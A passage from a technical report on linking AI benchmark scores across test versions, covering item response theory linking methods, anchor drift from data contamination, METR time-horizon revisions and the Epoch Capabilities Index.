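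With fewer than about a hundred unrelated models, a sensible default is the Rasch model for right-or-wrong items, with the guessing floor fixed at one divided by the number of options, and the partial credit model with equal discriminations for rubric items. The evaluator should fit the two formats separately before combining them, because they may measure different abilities. Hofmann and colleagues found that one joint scale across their six benchmarks worked worse than a separate scale for each. If the separate fits give clearly different gains, the joint estimate is a compromise between them, and the evaluator should report all three estimates.

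## Linking results when the benchmark itself changes

Each fitted scale has its own zero and unit, which becomes a practical problem whenever maintainers revise a benchmark. They add harder items, correct answer keys and drop faulty questions, while developers withdraw old models. If model A took version 1 and its successor B took version 2, someone has to link the two versions before the difference between the models' scores can count as a gain.

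Exam boards routinely link scores across versions of a test. *The behavior of linking items in test equating* (Haertel, 2004) gives the example of professional certification, where the passing standard has to stay constant from one form of the test to the next. Most benchmark revisions call for linking rather than strict equating, because the maintainers want the new version to be harder.

### Common items and common models

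An evaluator can connect two versions through items that appear in both or through models that took both.

Suppose 50 common items appear in both versions of a benchmark, and older models took version 1 while newer models took version 2. The evaluator can use the difference in scores on these 50 items to estimate how far apart the two groups are in ability, and then work out how hard the new items are. This doesn't require access to the old models, but the 50 items need to work the same way for both groups, with the same wording, answer options, key, rubric and judge, and they need to resemble the rest of the test.

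With common models, the evaluator runs some older models on version 2. Their abilities haven't changed, so any difference between their results on the two versions comes from the versions. This works even if the maintainers replaced every item, but the old models must still be available and run under the same conditions as before.

Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists both designs among the standard ones. In a third standard design, testers give each version of the test to a random sample of the same population, so any difference in average score comes from the test. That design can't link generations of AI models, because the generations are not random samples from the same population.

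Old models quickly become unavailable. METR, a research organisation, estimates models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 but re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old set. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, some would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets them call tools, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR did run o1-preview and a version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before they were withdrawn. Maintainers who expect to revise a benchmark should likewise run existing models on their new items as soon as they have them.

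An anchor model also must not have helped choose the new items. GPT-4o helped filter the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, so it scores lower there than its ability warrants. An evaluator who used GPT-4o to link an older test to the exam would overestimate the exam's difficulty and, as a result, the ability of newer models.

### Converting one scale into the other

If the same item response model fits both versions, the two ability scales differ only in zero and unit, and a straight line converts one into the other:

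θ_old = A × θ_new + B.

Difficulties convert the same way as abilities, discriminations are divided by A, and guessing floors stay the same. The task is to find A and B.

Mean–sigma linking finds them from the anchors' difficulties. The evaluator estimates each anchor's difficulty b separately in the two fits and chooses the line that gives the anchors the same mean and standard deviation on both scales:

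A = SD(b_old) / SD(b_new)

B = mean(b_old) − A × mean(b_new).

Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −1.25, −0.75 and −0.25 on the new one. The old difficulties are spread twice as widely, so A = 2. The means are 0 and −0.75, so B = 0 − 2 × (−0.75) = 1.5. The conversion is

θ_old = 2θ_new + 1.5.

Putting the anchors back in confirms it, since −1.25 becomes −1, −0.75 becomes 0 and −0.25 becomes 1.

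Suppose model A has an ability of 0.5 on the old scale and its successor, model B, has an ability of −0.1 on the new one. Without linking, B appears 0.6 worse than A. Converted to the old scale, B's ability is 2 × (−0.1) + 1.5 = 1.3, which is 0.8 higher than A's.

Real anchors don't line up this neatly, and when there are few of them, one poor estimate can badly distort the link. If the hardest anchor's new difficulty were estimated at +0.25 instead of −0.25, the linking constants would be A = 1.31 and B = 0.76. Model B's ability would then be 0.63 on the old scale, and the gain would fall from 0.8 to 0.13.

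Mean–sigma linking is fragile partly because it gives every anchor's difficulty equal weight, even when the data barely determine it. For an item with a discrimination of 0.3, raising the difficulty from 2 to 3 lowers the success rate of a model with ability 0 only from 35% to 29%, so the estimated difficulty can easily be off by a whole logit. For an item with a discrimination of 2, a one-logit shift can change the success rate from 73% to 27%, yet mean–sigma linking gives both shifts the same weight.

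Characteristic-curve linking, usually called Stocking–Lord after its inventors, compares expected scores. At each ability, the evaluator adds up the expected scores on all the anchors, once with the old parameters and once with the new parameters converted by some trial values of A and B. A computer then searches for the values that make the two totals agree as closely as possible across the range of abilities, by minimising

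F(A, B) = sum over θ of [T_old(θ) − T_new(θ; A, B)]²,

where T is the total expected score on the anchors. The badly determined item hardly matters here, because both of its candidate difficulties give nearly the same expected scores.

This method also works for mixed formats, because a rubric item has an expected score just as a multiple-choice item does. But items worth more points have more influence. An anchor graded from 0 to 4 can change the total four times as much as a multiple-choice anchor, so any error in the judge's grading of it also has a larger effect.

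Both methods also work with common models. For mean–sigma linking, the evaluator uses the models' abilities on the two scales in place of the anchors' difficulties. Li, Tang and colleagues did this in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) with more than 3,000 language models and items from five benchmarks. Fitting all the items at once would have taken too much computation, so they fitted groups of at least 100 items separately and used the models to put the groups on one scale. They also report that the item parameters transferred reasonably well to newer models and to model families left out of the calibration.

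Their case was ideal because every model had answered every item. With a smaller set of common models, unequal precision can bias the conversion. Suppose the models' true abilities have a standard deviation of 1 on both scales, but the standard error of each estimate is 0.3 on the old version and 0.6 on the shorter new one. Random error raises the standard deviations of the estimated abilities to about 1.04 and 1.17. Mean–sigma linking then gives A ≈ 0.9 instead of 1, which shrinks every gain between models on the new version by about a tenth. The evaluator should subtract the error variance from each observed variance before taking the ratio of standard deviations.

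### Fitting the versions together

Joint calibration, also called concurrent calibration, avoids the conversion. The evaluator puts the results from both versions into one table, leaves blanks where a model didn't take an item, and fits a single item response model to everything. The items or models common to both versions place them on the same scale. This uses all the data in one step, but a prior that assumes both generations come from one population pulls the newer models' ability estimates down towards the shared average and understates the gain. The prior should give each generation its own mean and spread.

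The larger drawback is that each new version of the benchmark requires a new fit, which changes the ability estimates the evaluator has already published.

Fixed-parameter calibration keeps the anchor items' parameters fixed across benchmark versions. The evaluator estimates them once, when fitting the first version. When new items arrive, a group of models answers both the anchors and the new items, and the evaluator estimates only the new items' parameters. The fixed anchors set the scale's zero and unit, so the new items' parameters are directly on the old scale.

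Habba, Itzhak and colleagues brought this method from educational testing to language-model benchmarks in *Growing Pains* (2026). They used a 2PL that gives each model several abilities instead of one. After fitting the first dataset, they grouped its items by their fitted parameters, kept the most representative item from each group as an anchor, and froze it. Then they added further datasets one at a time. They tested this on 395 models with the six datasets of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and on 428 models with MMLU's 57 subjects treated as separate datasets.

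With 100 anchors per dataset, the method predicted a model's accuracy on a full dataset to within 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error didn't build up as datasets were added. On the leaderboard data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual order was 0.94, the same as for joint calibration, which needed more resources with each added dataset. Randomly sampling 100 items per dataset reached 0.91, so the method's advantage over it was modest. On MMLU, with 100 anchors per subject, all three methods reached 0.98.

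The choice of anchors mattered more. When Habba and colleagues picked the most discriminating items instead of a representative spread, the prediction error rose substantially. Such items tend to cluster in a narrow region of the scale and measure models elsewhere on it poorly. The number of reference models mattered too. On the leaderboard data, 25 models gave unstable results and about 100 gave reliable ones, though 25 were enough for MMLU.

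These results don't fully show how well the method would work across generations. The researchers simulated time passing by adding existing datasets in random order, so the models didn't get systematically stronger from one step to the next. The leaderboard also has no datasets that need a judge with a rubric. All of them are multiple-choice except one, which consists of school mathematics problems with numerical answers.

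A much stronger model may also fall outside the range that the anchors cover. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, built a scale that can be extended. They ran nine reference models 40 times on every item, estimated the item difficulties with a Rasch model, and then kept those difficulties fixed. A new model first answers these anchor items. If its ability is above or below their range, a search program composes new items until it finds some that the model passes about half the time. The nine reference models then answer the new items too, which places those items on the original scale.

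The reference models limit how far the scale can extend. A model four logits below an item's difficulty passes it 1.8% of the time, so in 40 attempts it has about an even chance of never passing. If all nine reference models fail every time, we can tell that the item is hard but not how hard. A panel can therefore extend the scale perhaps three or four logits beyond its strongest member, and going further requires adding a stronger model.

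| Method | How it connects the versions | Published old scores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean–sigma | Matches the mean and spread of anchor difficulties | Stay the same | One badly estimated anchor can distort the link |
| Stocking–Lord | Matches expected total scores on the anchors | Stay the same | Graded anchors dominate through their points |
| Joint calibration | Fits all versions at once | Change with every fit | Cost grows with each version |
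| Fixed-parameter calibration | Fits new items with the anchors frozen | Stay the same | Errors in the first fit persist |

The Rasch model, the default for small panels, gives all items the same discrimination, so A is fixed at 1 and the link reduces to a shift B, the average difference between the anchors' old and new difficulties.

### Whether multiple-choice anchors are enough

Multiple-choice anchors are attractive for a mixed-format benchmark because they can be scored without a judge. They are enough to link the multiple-choice part, but they are enough to link the whole benchmark only if scores on the two formats change together. Educational testers have found that these scores often don't.

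Kim and colleagues compared four designs for linking two mixed-format tests taken by different groups. The first used only multiple-choice anchors. The second and third used anchors of both formats, but the second kept the original grades, while the third regraded the earlier group's written answers. The fourth, a hybrid, used no anchor test and instead had some people take both versions and compared equivalent groups. The first two designs had large bias, and the hybrid had the smallest overall error.

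Liao and colleagues summarise a later version of that study, in which multiple choice made up only a third of the total score and the anchor about a sixth. The two designs without rescoring were each off by about 1.5 raw points. The multiple-choice anchor had about three times the error of the mixed anchor with rescored answers.

Their own study, on the licensing test for educators, was a more favourable case for multiple-choice anchors. The testers gave each of two forms twice, so the whole multiple-choice part could serve as the anchor. The study compared the results with a link that used every item and the rescored written answers, and it treated an error of half a raw point as large.

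| Anchor | Typical error, form A (raw points) | Typical error, form B (raw points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice only, all earlier test-takers | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Multiple choice only, rescored sample | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Both formats, no rescoring | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Both formats, rescored by one grader | 0.20–0.30 | 0.13–0.20 |

Among the middle 80% of test-takers, the multiple-choice anchor had errors between 0.34 and 0.50. For very weak and very strong test-takers, it did worse than the unrescored mixed anchor. It may therefore work poorly for the newest AI models, which usually score at the top of the range. Rescoring with one grader worked nearly as well as the full procedure with two. However, the low error is partly due to the study's design, because the standard of comparison was also a rescored link.

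The results also show why graded anchors need rescoring. On form A, the new graders were stricter than the old ones, which lowered the average total by 0.84 points. On form B, they were more lenient, which raised it by 0.72. The original grades could not have revealed either shift, and because the shifts went in opposite directions, a standard correction would not have fixed both.

An unnoticed change of judge does more damage in a link than in a single score. In the invented benchmark, the new judge raised A's open-ended score from 40% to 48%, or about 0.33 logits. If 40% of the anchors in a Rasch link are open-ended and the new judge makes each look 0.33 logits easier, the average anchor difficulty falls by 0.13 logits. The link then adds 0.13 logits to the estimated ability of every model that takes the new version, including the part based on multiple-choice items. Rescoring the old models'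 stored anchor answers with the new judge removes this error.

Walker and Kim (2010) write in *Examining Two Strategies to Link Mixed-Format Tests Using Multiple-Choice Anchors* that multiple-choice anchors can safely link such tests if both parts measure the same thing. The simulations that Liao and colleagues review give different thresholds for how strongly the two parts must correlate. One found that a correlation of 0.70 keeps the error under half a point, another found that 0.50 can be enough, and a third found large bias at 0.60. The 0.70 figure came from groups whose average anchor scores differed by a tenth of a standard deviation. Successive generations of AI models often differ by far more, and a larger gap allows results on the two formats to diverge more, so these thresholds are probably too low for benchmarks.

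The problem is deeper when the maintainers replace all the open-ended items and only new models take the replacements, because the scores then can't separate improvement in the models from a change in item difficulty. Suppose B's multiple-choice gain over A is 1.18 logits after correcting for guessing, and B scores 60% on the new open-ended items where A scored 40% on the old ones. If, for simplicity, all items within each part are equally hard, the open-ended difference is 0.81 logits. A link through the multiple-choice items assumes that B also gained 1.18 logits on the open-ended part, which implies that the new open-ended items are 0.37 logits harder than the old ones. If B had really improved by only 0.5 logits on open-ended questions, the new items would be 0.31 logits easier, and the scores would be the same. The open-ended answers don't affect the estimated gain, because the link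 uses them only to estimate how hard the new items are.

Running older models on the new open-ended items solves this. It matches the part of Kim and colleagues' hybrid design in which the same people took both versions. The evaluator then doesn't need graded anchor items but must use the same judge for both generations' answers. If the old models are no longer available, the next best option is to keep some open-ended items as anchors and rescore the stored answers. An evaluator who can do neither should link only the multiple-choice part and make no claim about improvement on the open-ended part.

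### Anchors that go bad

An anchor item must keep the same difficulty relative to the other items. Its relative difficulty can change when its answer enters models' training data, when the maintainers change its answer key, or when newer models all get it right.

Suppose a one-parameter item response model has five anchor items with old difficulties of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle item leaks into training data and becomes 2 logits easier for new models, while the other four don't change. The average difficulty falls from 0 to −0.4. Linking by matching the averages adds 0.4 to everything on the new scale, so every new model's ability is overestimated by 0.4 logits. If the old model A has an ability of 0.5 and the new model B has a true ability of 1.3, B's estimate is 1.7, and the gain appears to be 1.2 instead of 0.8.

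Freezing the anchors' parameters doesn't prevent a leaked anchor from inflating a new model's estimated ability. If all five anchors have difficulty 0 and the model's true ability is also 0, one leaked anchor raises its expected score on them from 2.5 to about 2.9 out of 5. Under the frozen difficulties, that score corresponds to an ability of about 0.3.

The usual check compares each anchor's old and new difficulties after linking. In the example, the leaked item appears 1.6 logits too easy and the other four each appear 0.4 too hard, because linking on the average difference spreads the leaked item's error across all five. The median difference is 0, so linking on it instead shows the leaked item's full 2-logit shift. The evaluator then drops that item, links again and repeats the check until no anchor stands out.

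The smallest drift this check can detect depends on the number of models. In a Rasch model, results from 20 models with abilities near an item's difficulty give an estimate of that difficulty with a standard error of about 0.45 logits at best, so the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.63. A drift of 2 logits would be easy to see, but a drift of half a logit would be hard to distinguish from noise. Even with 100 models on each side, a half-logit drift would be borderline. If B is the only new model, there is only one new mark per item, so the evaluator can't check individual anchors.

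A correlation between the two sets of difficulties is not a sufficient check, because one leaked item among a hundred would hardly change it. Liao and colleagues found that the proportions of right answers on their repeated items correlated at about 0.99, but they also plotted every item and looked for outliers.

Dropping anchors can hide real progress. If a new generation has improved at probability, for example, the probability items will all look easier than the rest, and dropping them will remove part of that improvement from the measured gain. Evaluators should set the rule for dropping anchors before they see the results, and report the gain both with and without the dropped items.

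Comparing the anchors with each other cannot detect a leak that affects them all equally. If the whole public part of a benchmark entered the training data and every item became 1 logit easier, the model's scores on those items would be the same as if its ability had risen by 1 logit. Only items that never leaked can distinguish the two cases. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) applies this check to its own tasks, about 15% of which are public. Removing the public tasks changed most models' estimated time horizons by 5% to 10%, in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

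METR doubts that contamination explains the gap between public and private tasks, although it looks like contamination. Most of the gap came from five public machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can move an estimate. A gap between public and private items is therefore a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough on its own to tell a leak from a real strength.

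Corrected keys are easier to deal with because the maintainers know which items they changed. If they stored the old models' answers, they can mark those answers again with the new key and keep the item in the anchor set. Otherwise, it counts as a new item. If an anchor item's key is still wrong, stronger models disagree with it more often, so the item appears to become harder with each generation and the link understates the gain, which is the opposite of a leak's effect.

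A saturated anchor, which every new model answers correctly, has no finite difficulty on the new scale. A prior gives it one, but usually makes the item look harder than it is, which again understates the gain. Wang and colleagues keep an item only if at least one reference model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. They explain that the average pass rate is a poor substitute. If eight models always pass an item and a ninth always fails, the average is 89%, but the data still don't determine the item's difficulty. Anchors that suited the old generation tend to saturate with the new one, so a good set includes items that were hard for the old models.

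### Two links put to the test

METR's revision shows how changing a benchmark can affect a measured gain even when most of the precautions are in place. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the content or estimated human completion time of 53, leaving 102 tasks the same in both sets. Seven models in its comparison have estimates from both sets.

| Model | Time horizon, version 1.0 (minutes) | Time horizon, version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
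|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Version 1.1 lowered the horizon estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones. From GPT-4 0314 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on version 1.0 and 61-fold on version 1.1. Comparing GPT-4's version 1.0 estimate with GPT-5's version 1.1 estimate gives 40-fold growth, which matches neither. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time is 165 days on version 1.0 and 131 days on version 1.1.

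METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation. It had also moved to a new harness, but the estimates were nearly the same when it ran three models on the new tasks under both harnesses. METR says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulties because it had no strict rule for selecting them. Its scale bases a task's difficulty on the time people need, but the shifts in the table suggest that anchors are still necessary, since two tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for a model. People's times are also uncertain at the top of the scale, where METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

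Costa (2026) tested this link in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* by plotting the seven models' horizons on version 1.1 against those on version 1.0, both on a logarithmic scale, and fitting a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, preserving the ratios between models. He found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. When he left out one model at a time, the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275.

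The same method gives a slope of about 1.26 for the seven pairs in the table. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Costa's later data may reflect this. METR didn't need a link for the correction because it still had the results of every attempt and could refit the model to them.

Costa's other test links MMLU to MMLU-Pro, using six models that have scores on both. Here the result depends on how he expresses the scores.

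| Scale for both scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit (based on the normal curve) | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

On the logit and probit scales, MMLU-Pro looks like a uniformly harder MMLU, so a constant shift would convert scores on one into scores on the other. In percentage points, differences between models are almost a third larger on MMLU-Pro. Costa warns that logits and probits, though more natural for scores with a floor and a ceiling, are not necessarily correct. MMLU-Pro also uses a different selection of questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning. He therefore treats the comparison as a stress test of linking and doesn't claim that the two benchmarks measure the same ability.

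With so few models, a slope near 1 is weak evidence that a simple shift is right. The interval for the logit slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159. Costa calculates that each link had an 80% chance of detecting a departure from a slope of 1 only if the departure was about 25% or more. A 10% departure would still distort any gain by a tenth, and he estimates that detecting one would take 31 common models for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link. These numbers assume the same noise and spread of scores as in his data. His method also ignores error in the old scores, which usually makes a slope look flatter than it is, so METR's scale may be stretched somewhat more than he estimates.

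Evaluators can use fewer common models if the models' scores on the old version are widely spread. Doubling that spread halves the standard error of the slope, which would otherwise take four times as many models. About ten well-spaced models could therefore replace METR's 31. They should range from weak to strong, but none should score at the floor or ceiling of either version.

Anchor models should also stay available. None of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's record has a METR time horizon, so every model that could serve as an anchor there can be withdrawn by its developer. Costa recommends that evaluators run a standing panel of open-weight models on every new version. Anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can run these models on version 5 of a benchmark as easily as on version 1.

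## Combining whole benchmarks when question-level results are missing

Costa's links needed only total scores, but the scores had to come from several models that had taken both tests. Two generations often share no benchmark, because developers report the tests that are hard at the time and drop them once their models score near the ceiling. The release notes for A and B may therefore list different benchmarks, with a single percentage for each and no question-level results.

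The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links whole-benchmark scores through the other models that took the same tests. Epoch AI launched it in October 2025, after a joint project with researchers at Google DeepMind.

### One curve per benchmark

The method treats a whole benchmark as if it were one large item. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

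This is the 2PL curve from item response theory, except that it gives the share of the benchmark a model gets right instead of its chance of getting one item right. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%), and α is the slope of the benchmark's curve.

The fit uses only percentage scores, so question format doesn't matter to it. The 59 entries in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* cover multiple choice (GPQA Diamond), exact answers (FrontierMath), short answers marked by a judge (SimpleQA Verified), a writing test with rubric scores, and Humanity's Last Exam, which mixes formats. Before the fit, Epoch rescales scores to account for guessing and known faulty items.

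In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. The gaps don't prevent the fit as long as the benchmarks are linked by models they have in common, directly or through other benchmarks. Few models get an informative score on both FrontierMath and WinoGrande, an old common-sense test that recent models would nearly ace. But the two are still connected if some models were tested on WinoGrande and MMLU, others on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, and others on GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath. An error in one link of this chain affects everything beyond it, so Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

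They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores (least squares), with a small penalty that discourages extreme values. They also had to choose a zero and a unit for the scale, so they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

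Predicted scores typically differed from actual scores by about 10 percentage points. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and neither was clearly better at predicting scores held out of the fit. But the two shapes imply very different gains near the ceiling, because the straight line counts every percentage point equally and the S-shaped curve measures gains in logits. The size of a gain on a nearly saturated benchmark therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, and these data give little basis for making that choice.

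### What the slope does

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index's current scale. WeirdML, a machine-learning coding test, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| Capability on the index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
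| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same 10-point rise in capability adds 20 percentage points to the score on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% is a change of 2.77 logits, and dividing that by the slope gives the capability gain needed, about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A benchmark has a shallow slope when its items vary widely in difficulty, because improving models then solve only a few more items at a time. If the items are about equally hard, models become able to solve them at about the same capability level, so scores rise quickly.

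Steeper benchmarks also have more influence on a model's estimated capability. When a model scores near 50% on both tests, and both are equally noisy, ARC-AGI has roughly (0.21/0.08)², or seven, times as much influence as the other test. However, it saturates sooner.

Which format's gain seems larger can depend on the slopes. In the invented benchmark, the gain from A to B was 1.18 logits on multiple choice after the guessing correction and 0.81 on open-ended questions. If both parts have a slope of 0.1, these are gains of 11.8 and 8.1 index points. If the multiple-choice slope is 0.2 instead, the multiple-choice gain is only 5.9 points, less than the open-ended gain. Scores from A and B alone fit many different curves, so the slopes have to be estimated from the scores of a panel of other models on the same tests.

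An evaluator could also fit separate indices for multiple-choice and judge-graded benchmarks, given enough of each. Epoch AI fits separate indices for subjects such as mathematics and software engineering, and requires at least two benchmarks in a domain before it scores a model there. A model with a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160, even if its own general index is 155. Indices for each format would work the same way.

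If a more lenient judge grades every model's answers, the fit mostly absorbs the change by lowering that benchmark's estimated difficulty. If the judge grades only the newer models, their capability appears to rise. For example, if it raises a model's score from 40% to 48% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the model looks 3.3 index points more capable on that benchmark alone. If the model has scores on eight equally informative benchmarks, its overall capability estimate rises by about 0.4 points.

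### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. The new model uses the same curve but makes different assumptions about how far actual scores differ from it.

Least squares treats a 6-point miss the same everywhere on the scale. In the Bayesian version, scores scatter around the expected score μ with a standard deviation of

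2σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ)),

where σ_b is the noise of benchmark b at an expected score of 50%. If σ_b is 0.10, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and under 3 points at 98%. Scoring 6 points below expectation is therefore unremarkable in the middle of the scale and surprising near the top.

A normal distribution with that spread would allow scores above 100%, so Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which covers only the range between 0 and 1:

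score ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ), with κ = (1 − 4σ_b²) / (4σ_b²).

When σ_b = 0.10, κ is 24, and the score of a model expected to get 50% follows Beta(12, 12). The distribution can't produce scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch changes 0 to 0.001 and 1 to 0.999 before fitting.

The model estimates a separate σ_b for each benchmark from the data. A benchmark whose scores closely follow the general pattern gets a small σ_b and more influence. This can help with open-ended benchmarks, since erratic grading should produce a large σ_b and reduce their weight. It does not correct for a judge that consistently favours newer models.

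The beta likelihood also gives extreme scores more weight than least squares does. A score near 95% has about 1/28 of the influence of a score near 50% on the same benchmark under least squares, but about 1/5 under the beta likelihood. An uncorrected faulty item that keeps every strong model below 95% therefore distorts the estimates more than it would under least squares.

Epoch AI has also tightened its rule for including a model. It used to accept any model with at least four benchmark scores, but now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after the rescaling. A model with three scores of 98% and one of 1% would have passed the old rule, although those scores show only that three of the benchmarks are much too easy for it and the fourth is much too hard. Once a model qualifies, Epoch AI uses all its scores, including the extreme ones.

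Epoch gives capability and difficulty wide, flat priors. This avoids understating gains, as a shared prior can in joint calibration. But Epoch estimates slopes and noise levels using information from all the benchmarks, so a benchmark with little data gets a slope closer to the typical one.

Finally, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the fitted results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The gain between these two models is therefore 20 points by definition. If later data suggest that GPT-5 was 10% further ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than previously thought, the gain will still be 20 points, and every other gap on the index will shrink by about 9%. The two models also have no error interval, because fixing their scores moves all the uncertainty about them to the other models.

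The pinned scale makes the older results easier to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart in the 2025 paper and are 20 points apart on the pinned scale, so one old unit is about 24 points.

### How fast the index rises

Ho and colleagues looked at frontier models, those with the highest capability of any model when they came out. From 2023, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or roughly 13 points on today's scale. They repeated the fit 100 times, each time leaving out a random subset of benchmarks, and the median rise was 0.54 units a year, so no single benchmark seems to drive the result.

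They then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, estimating its date from the data. The break came in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. These rates are about 8 and 16 points a year on the current scale. Epoch AI later reported about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after.

Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a real change of pace by simulating models whose capabilities began to rise faster in 2027 while the benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. A typical setup had 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over a decade, with each model taking a random quarter of the benchmarks. They counted an acceleration as detected when the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all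 models sped up. Noise made the biggest difference, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

Ho and colleagues also ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average (14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window). Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 50% probability to about 72%. The method may well do worse on real data, because the simulated scores came from the same formula that it fits. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. The historical factor of 1.95 was just below their threshold of 2, so it didn't count as a detection.

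Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a better test because it compares curves by how well they predict later models. It tested eight, from a single straight line to a curve that approaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each one to the data up to some point, predicted the following six months, and then repeated this with one more observation each time. For three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

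The three measures that accelerated were the index itself, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. The fourth, built from WeirdML, followed a single straight line with no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could have missed one. Epoch AI also points out that the three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically, which makes it easy for developers to train models on these tasks. On a mixed-format benchmark, the faster pace may apply much more to exact-answer questions than to essays.

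METR's time horizons are now one of the benchmarks in the index. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

The newest rates from Epoch AI use data from 1 September 2026 and put progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The lines run through record-setting models only, 13 with reasoning and 10 without. These are the records from GPT-5 onwards:

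| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.06 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.07 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.55 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.48 |

GPT-5.6 Sol (161.06) and Claude Opus 5 (161.59) followed in July without setting a record. The data predate GPT-6 Astra. By mid-August the trend line had reached 164.5, two points above Fable 5's score. This gap isn't evidence of a slowdown, because Epoch AI expected the next record to be between 161.2 and 169.9.

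### Double counting and benchmarks that look too hard

The index weights benchmarks rather than questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty therefore roughly doubles its weight, although the questions and answers are the same. Suppose a model has two equally informative scores, one implying a capability of 150 and the other 156. Its estimated capability is 153. If the maintainers of the second benchmark publish its two halves separately, and each half also implies 156, the estimate rises to 154.

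The noise term in the Bayesian version corrects only part of this. Half a benchmark has fewer questions, so its score is noisier, and a larger σ_b can account for that. But much of the scatter comes from particular strengths, such as a model being unusually good at coding for its general level. Both halves of a coding benchmark show that strength, and the fit counts it twice, as if the halves were independent evidence. Rubric criteria that grade the same answer cause the same problem in item response models.

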